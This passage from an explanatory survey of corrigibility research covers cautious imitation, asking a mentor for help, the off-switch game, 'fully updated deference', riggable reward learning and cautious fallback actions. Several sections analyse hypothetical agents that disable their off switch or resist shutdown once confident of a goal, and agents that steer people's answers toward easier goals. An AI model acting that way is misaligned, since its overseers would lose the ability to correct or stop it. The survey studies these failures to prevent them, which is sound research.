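where |*A*| is the number of actions, *w* is the prior probability of the true mentor-model, and a smaller α makes the imitator keep more models. If all the models of the travel agent started out equally probable, this limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked fewer than 500 times. Designers also have to choose α well below *w*, which they would have to estimate.

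In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post announcing the work, alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the learner could ask only a few questions. He imagined *N* hypotheses about the mentor and *N* decisions. At each decision, some hypothesis implies that the action supported by the others would be catastrophic, and at one decision that hypothesis is correct. The learner doesn't know which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1 divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. For a realistic model of a person, that probability could be astronomically small.

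Cohen replied that ordinary observations would rule out large fractions of the wrong models at once, so the number of questions would grow much more slowly at first. In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Here δ is the lowest prior probability the true hypothesis could have, and ε is the highest total prior probability of hypotheses that might be deliberately misleading. Christiano accepted the sketch for mentors who never act randomly, but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

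*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using the cautious imitator to restrain reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model for reward while penalizing it for departing from a trusted base policy. If that policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, training can exploit strange actions that it is too uncertain to rule out. With the cautious imitator as the base, the rule becomes roughly "Don't do anything I might never do", but people may have to remain available to answer the imitator's questions.

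### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

Bayesian learners have to calculate the probabilities of all their models, which is usually impractical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead had the learner rely on the similarity between situations. At each step it observes an input, then acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout:

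*P*(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks lower a product of payoffs much more than they lower an average. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps loses only 0.001 per step, but has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, and the goal is for this total gap to approach zero. The learner never observes its payoffs, since surviving a risky action doesn't reveal how risky it was.

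The learner can apply the mentor's answers to new situations because of an assumption called local generalization. If *x* and *x*′ are two inputs and *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for *x*, then

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

In other words, an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. If *L* is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying the action adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

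This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which a learner asks the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, and *L* is 1. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over the whole run the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe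 altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two sufficient conditions:

- **Finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best learner, if some policy in the class is always right.
- **Finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.** VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. Inputs are smooth if chance plays enough of a part that they can't be concentrated in a tiny region.

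For example, the class of rules "jump if the obstacle is closer than a threshold distance" has infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of only 1. An opponent can force any number of mistakes by choosing distances ever closer to the unknown threshold, which makes the Littlestone dimension infinite. The VC dimension is 1 because no threshold makes the agent jump for a distant obstacle but not for a closer one.

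Under either condition, the algorithm's regret and the fraction of time steps on which it asks the mentor both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The algorithm combines two procedures. The first limits how often it proposes a wrong action by keeping a weight for each of many candidate policies, asking the mentor at random times, and reducing the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. The second limits the harm a wrong action can do by asking the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation.

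### Earning reward when actions are irreversible

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that also need to earn reward, in environments where actions affect later situations and nothing resets. They measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and comparing the rewards from their separate runs. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that earns 1 point per step and the agent's leads to a state that earns nothing and can't be left, the agent's regret keeps growing. A comparison that started from the agent's new state would miss the mistake, because the mentor couldn't earn anything from there either.

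The proof has three stages:

1. It converts a learner that receives the right answer after every step into one that learns only from randomly timed questions.
2. It adds the similarity check, which turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. It shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last stage treats any harmful change in where an action leads as a kind of catastrophe. If the total chance of such a change over *T* steps is at most *R*, the expected loss is at most about *T* × *R*, because a change can lose the agent up to 1 point on each remaining step. The average loss per step is therefore at most about *R*, which approaches zero as the planned run gets longer.

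Unlike Kosoy's proof, this one allows infinitely many states. But the learner may still need to ask a very large number of questions, because it has to cover the space of possible situations. If situations have *n* dimensions, the limit on questions over *T* steps grows roughly like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that limit allows questions on 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with 10, and 93% with 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

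### Applying the proofs to an ambiguous goal

These learners get information about the goal in different ways, and each proof requires different facts to be among the learner's hypotheses.

| Learner | Source of information about the goal | What its hypotheses must include | Performance it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Observed rewards | The true world, including its rewards, and the mentor's policy | At least the mentor's |
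| Delegative learner (Kosoy) | A reward function supplied by the designers | The true environment and the advisor's policy | The best possible |
| Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The mentor's actions | The mentor's policy | The mentor's |
| Similarity-based learner (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor's actions | The mentor's policy | The mentor's |

Kosoy's theorem doesn't address goal ambiguity, because the agent already has the right reward function and can use it to evaluate a level where the coin has moved. The other three learners could face the CoinRun problem. Unlike KnowNo's conformal guarantee, their guarantees don't require new situations to be statistically similar to earlier ones, although the similarity-based learner may need smooth inputs. These learners can keep learning from the mentor after the coin moves, whereas the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues tested learned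 nothing from the help it received.

However, every proof, like the KWIK guarantee, depends on realizability. The pessimistic agent's designers don't have to define the disaster they want to avoid, but its world-models must be able to detect it. In CoinRun, the models would need some information about coins.

A larger class of models makes realizability more plausible but is harder to compute with. Cohen and Hutter let their agent consider every world-model that a program could compute within certain limits, but they acknowledge that their method is practical only for very simple classes. The 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues replaces an infinite class of policies with a finite approximation of up to (41/ε)^*d* policies, where *d* is the VC dimension and ε the allowed error. If *d* is 10 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 10³⁶.

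The similarity-based learner also needs a measure of distance that reflects which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. They argue that the learner needs only to recognize unfamiliar situations, which is easier than fully describing how they differ. But the proof assumes that the learner recognizes them perfectly, and they acknowledge that perfect out-of-distribution detection remains a major open problem.

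In CoinRun, a distance based on the trained agent's features would probably not reflect the coin's move, since those features apparently don't represent the coin. The level would seem almost identical to one where the mentor ran right, so the similarity check would let the agent run past the coin. Local generalization would also be false for this distance, because two situations almost no distance apart would require different actions.

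The algorithm's random questions could still reveal the problem. If the agent asked one when the coin was in the middle of a level, the mentor's answer would be evidence against "run right", provided that the class included a policy that goes to the coin. This may take several questions, and the agent could make an irreversible mistake first.

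## Uncertainty about what people want as a reason to defer

The learners in these proofs defer because their designers gave them a rule for doing so. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different reason to defer. If an agent's only objective is to give a person what they want, and it doesn't know what that is, then letting the person correct it serves that objective.

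### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modeled uncertainty about what a person wants as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a set of candidate goals and a probability for each, and learns more by observing what the person does.

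The game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot observes someone's behavior, assumes it is close to optimal, and infers the reward function behind it. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own would watch a person make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, so it would make coffee for the person.

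Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them, which is often a poor way to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, and the robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 points. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person loses 0.04 points on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

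*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot that sees a person take the best action for their goal cannot become certain of that goal if the action is also best for another goal, however rational the person is. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, a person who wants the coin runs right, and so does a person who wants to reach the wall. A person who knew that the agent was learning could demonstrate on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

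### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to an agent that can disable its own off switch. The agent is considering an action worth *u* to the person, but it is uncertain about *u*. It has three options:

- It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth *u*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
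- It can defer, which here means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

A rational person who knows *u* allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the agent off if *u* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the larger of *u* and 0. This is never less than *u* and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

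Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the agent thinks that *u* could be either positive or negative. This is a special case of the value of information, because the agent learns from the person's decision whether *u* is positive. If lightning triggered the off switch at random, the agent would learn nothing about *u* and would have no reason to keep the switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the judge stops every harmful action. If the judge errs with probability *e*, some good actions don't happen and some harmful ones do, so deferring is worth

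0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below one third. The limit becomes much stricter as the agent grows more confident that the action is good:

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
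| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | None |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They also studied a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

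Δ = σ² E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*u*) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′(*u*) is how steeply that probability rises with *u*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on *u*. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

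Later work extended the analysis to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that when people have limited rationality, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

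An agent can be too uncertain about what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the agent has a correct model of what the person might want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens without this assumption. In the paper's setup, a person gives a series of orders, and a robot uses them to infer the person's preferences and decide whether to obey. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that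 are best for the person.

A robot with an incomplete list of features can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, if a CoinRun agent's model of the player included the distance to the wall but nothing about coins, the agent might treat an order to jump for a coin as a mistake and ignore it. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely, while robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

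They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it would have followed each one had it seen no other orders. A robot that uses the single most likely estimate of the person's preferences should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. On CoinRun's training levels, however, an agent that modeled only the wall would pass, because every sensible order there also brings it closer to the wall.

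*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an agent's reason to defer. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error always takes the risky option. This loses 50 points in 5% of all runs, enough to make the average result negative whatever the person orders.

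Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty agent is uncertain about what the person wants, but not about the part of its code that is wrong, so it calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping. If designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the person can achieve an average of 0.9, but this fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the switch works. If they instead reward the agent for shutting down, an agent without the error may shut itself down too.

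Carey also describes an error that the test by Milli and colleagues would miss. If the robot's model treats two actions as the same and the robot always performs the worse one, the robot would seem to predict the person's orders perfectly while never carrying out the better action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never obey an order to do so.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that the agent has no incentive to remove, even if the rest of its code contains serious errors. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance game framework but does not build one.

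### Fully updated deference

Even without programming errors, the agent has less incentive to defer as it learns what people want. The online article *updated deference* argues that an agent might therefore resist being switched off from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the article in response to Russell's group, according to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

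The argument concerns an agent that has several candidate goals and believes people know which one is right. If people try to switch it off, that is evidence it has been pursuing the wrong goal, so it seems to have good reason to let them. But the agent may do even better by avoiding shutdown, learning which goal is right by observing people, and then pursuing that goal itself. In the earlier example, deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8. If the agent could learn for certain whether the action was good, deciding by itself would be worth 8. An agent that expects to learn this later has a reason now to protect its ability to act.

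Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about *u*. With other sources, they write, the agent might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

The article considers several possible solutions and rejects each one:

- **Make the agent believe that observing people can't reveal the right goal.** People's behavior would then tell it nothing about that goal, so it would have no reason to expect their decisions to be better than its own.
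- **Make people's behavior ambiguous between the goals.** If people can do something that is fairly good for every remaining goal, a more capable agent can probably do something even better for all of them.
- **Give the agent uncertainty that no evidence can resolve.** Once it had learned all it could, it would average over the remaining goals and behave as if it had one fixed goal.

The article agrees that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer, but argues that nobody knows how to write down a set of candidate goals and a learning rule that would reliably lead to the right goal. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is uncertain only about which color people want, so asking them would settle the color but not correct the larger mistake of filling the universe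 with paperclips.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about realizability, meaning whether the agent's candidate goals include the intended one. If they do, and the agent interprets people's behavior correctly, it can safely defer less as it learns. If the intended goal is missing, the agent will eventually become confident in a wrong goal and stop deferring just when people most need to correct it.

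### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows whether the action is good. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and found that an agent may do better by sometimes not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

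| Person's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person can't tell whether its code is old or new. The person's best policy is then to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and defers only when it has new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. Running old code without asking does little harm when that is the wrong choice, and it lets the person infer that any code the assistant asks about is new.

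Communication can solve this problem. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would allow only the two good combinations, worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But if it can't communicate everything, in some games giving the person more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

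Another approach is to reward deference separately instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions and proves that they are enough to make an agent accept correction in an adapted version of this game.

### Agents that do not value information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the result's assumptions about how agents make decisions. An agent that defers because it values information must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and learn the person's actual preferences from their response.

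Designers might have good reasons to build agents that don't maximize expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example, may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. According to Neth, any such chance means that it should reject information in some situations. These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. They also don't apply to every cautious agent. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for instance, plans for the worst case but has a separate rule for deferring.

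Neth's third objection is easier to quantify. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob then books only if Alice wants the hotel. A little noise removes this small advantage. If Rob mishears Alice's answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should ask only if ε is below about 1.2%.

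### Steering the answers

An agent that learns its goal from people's answers may be able to influence those answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother.

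A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn. A stricter requirement is that the process be "uninfluenceable", so that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. A process can be unriggable and still fail this stricter test. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that its goal will be for the other side to win. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning.

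The team tested the career example in a small grid world, where agents lost 0.1 points for each move. The standard agent took its goal from the first parent it asked, and if it asked neither, it considered the two goals equally likely. The comparison agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked, which the team treated as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Reward it expected | Reward under the correct goal | Comparison agent's reward |
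|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, the agents could learn what the parents would say. The standard agent therefore asked when the predicted answer was useful and avoided asking when it would have reduced the agent's reward.

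An assistance game rules this out in principle, because θ is fixed before the game starts and the person's answers are only evidence about it. An agent would gain nothing by prompting an answer that it recognized as false. This protection depends on a correct model of how people answer and on fixed preferences, but real preferences can change. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might itself change what Alice wants.

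Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal through a counterfactual, such as the instruction people would have written if they had never turned the agent on. But designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. The team also warns that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers may have to give up some ability to correct mistakes.

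### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the agent has to plan while uncertain about both the goal and the person's behavior. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the person knows the goal to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Even so, earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

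In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake.

The team first tried PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents, but the resulting assistant built essentially nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong, so it apparently learned to leave the blocks alone. Even with several adjustments, PPO assistants built at most about 7% of the house.

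AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. During training, a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The assistant can therefore dig a foundation, which requires little knowledge of the plan, while still uncertain about the decorations.

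Training also requires a model of the person. The team recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined the network with planning so that the simulated person built at a realistic speed. The table compares assistants working with this simulated person on houses not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
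|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

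This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while uncertain about a huge number of goals. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and every goal was a house from the same collection. One adjustment to PPO also shows how easily the incentives can change. The team rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to give it a clearer signal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

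### Systems trained in the usual way

An agent has an incentive to defer only if it treats the person's goal as unknown, and ordinary training does nothing to produce that uncertainty. A CoinRun agent's reward function has no unknown parameter that represents what the designers want. An agent that has learned to run to the right therefore has no reason to let a person stop it.

Ordinary language model training has a similar gap. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, RLHF does not encourage the model to remain uncertain about the user's goal, and it discourages the model from asking questions by optimizing for highly rated single responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that training mainly teaches models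 to answer questions and teaches them little about when they need clarification. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) finds that models often make confident assumptions about what a user wants early in a conversation and fail to recover from them.

Designers can add some of the missing uncertainty around an existing model. The method in *Flexible Agent Alignment* maintains and updates a list of plain-language hypotheses about the user's goals. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based on assistance games, has a language model play a user with each possible intention and predicts how that user would respond. Both methods represent uncertainty about the user's request, but not about the goal that the underlying model learned in training.

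Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions when the request left something out.

Such training could still leave it unclear whether the assistant's goal is to satisfy the user or the judge. An assistant that learned to satisfy the judge would ask users good questions throughout training, but it would have no reason to defer to a user whose wishes conflicted with what the judge would reward.

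## Acting cautiously when no one can be asked

An agent that is unsure of its goal needs a fallback action when nobody is watching who could switch it off and the answer to a question would come too late. Designers can choose one in advance, but an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. A delivery robot can usually stop on a sidewalk, while a car that stops in a highway lane may cause a crash. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for the agent to work out a cautious action itself.

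### Planning for the worst case over possible rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the intended goal, not as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no sensible value. A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior everywhere she tested the robot, so the robot should consider both possible. It does this in four steps:

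1. It takes the written reward function and a model of the training environment.
2. It calculates how a robot that followed this reward would behave in training, and summarizes the behavior as average features φ̃, such as the number of grass cells crossed.
3. It gives each possible set of weights *w* a probability proportional to P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*). P(*w*) is the prior probability, β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, and Z(*w*) corrects for weights that make all behavior look good.
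4. In a new environment, it samples some of these weights and chooses the route whose reward is highest under the worst sample.

If training contained no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on step 3, so the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each cell on the way costs 1. A short route crosses five cells, one of them lava, and a long route crosses nine cells of dirt:

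| Extra value of a lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −35 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +50 | 65 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | −35 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes average reward drives through the lava because the good and bad possibilities cancel out, while one that plans for the worst case takes the long route around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot sensed the terrain type directly. In the harder one, it received 50 noisy features per cell, and the designer had built no indicator for lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled every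 cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

Another test resembles CoinRun more closely. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass. The literal robot went to these cells if its reward happened to rely on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors read as the target. A CoinRun agent that planned this way would look for a route that reached both the coin and the right wall, though it would need both on its list of features.

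Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the designers set the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If they instead set the value of typical training behavior to zero, the robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best in preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

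The method makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things, good or bad, so it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also relies on realizability, meaning that some weighted sum of the robot's features must match the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this would probably fail if the robot represented terrain by its color values.

### Learning which actions are cautious

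In *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), an agent has to discover for itself which actions are safe. In the simplest task, it sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers call it "ask for help", but nobody answers, so it serves as a fallback. It is the best choice when the agent is less than 25% confident in every digit, as the agent should be when the image shows a boot.

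The agent learns a policy as follows:

1. It trains 2,000 networks to predict the reward for each action, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples.
2. It draws *N* of these networks at random and finds the *k* under which its current policy earns least.
3. It adjusts the policy to do better under those *k* networks, then repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new draw.

The networks all learn that the eleventh action earns 0.25 whatever the image shows. On an unfamiliar image, their estimates for the other ten actions differ, so the eleventh looks better in the worst case. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, and a separate policy calculated for each image, the agent chose the eleventh action for 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only 2% of digits. A policy based on one network chose it for about 2% of clothing images and 1% of letters. The letters that the cautious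 agent did guess at, such as "o" and "s", usually looked like digits.

The agent was much less cautious when a single policy had to cover all the images. It then chose the eleventh action for only 29% of clothing images and 6% of letters, because the calculation used the networks that were worst on average over the whole set.

The agents also needed enough data to learn caution. With only 1% of the training images and slightly noisy rewards, agents that planned for the worst case did not act cautiously, because their networks had not learned that the eleventh action was reliable. With enough data, the agents could learn to use different fallbacks in different situations. In one task, the extra action earned a small reward only when a signal in the image showed that help was available. The cautious agents used it only then, and otherwise made guesses with less at stake.

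The last task was a driving game. The car gained a point for each space it moved forward and lost points for hitting obstacles, which in training appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some networks had generalized from collisions in ditches to collisions on the road, which was enough to make the worst case bad.

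As with any ensemble, the agent acts cautiously only if at least one network predicts the danger. The method was practical only in small environments because it had to evaluate each policy exactly. It also assumed that the agent knew how its actions would change the world.

### Networks that drift toward a constant output

A single network can also become cautious on unfamiliar inputs if its designers choose the right training target. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight image and text datasets, a network's outputs often approached a constant as inputs became less familiar. That constant was close to the one that would minimize the average training loss if the network ignored its input.

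Unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the network's bias terms, which do not vary with the input and tend to produce something close to the best constant prediction.

Designers can make that constant a cautious choice. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes, and scores 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that chose the same class for every image would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to abstain.

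| What the network learns to predict | Best constant output | Action on very unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 10% for each class | Chooses a class |
| The reward for each action | −3.5 for each class, 0 for abstaining | Abstains |

Kang and colleagues compared both designs on four image datasets. The two designs earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the network that predicted rewards abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting network needs no ensemble or separate detector to do this.

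The drift toward a constant output does not always occur, for example on inputs designed to fool a network. The experiments also covered only single decisions. In CoinRun, moving the coin may be too small a change to cause the drift, and a policy that did drift toward its average behavior in training would mostly run to the right. Because the constant is the same for every input, it can't make a car wait in a parking lot but pull over on a highway.

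### Staying close to known behavior

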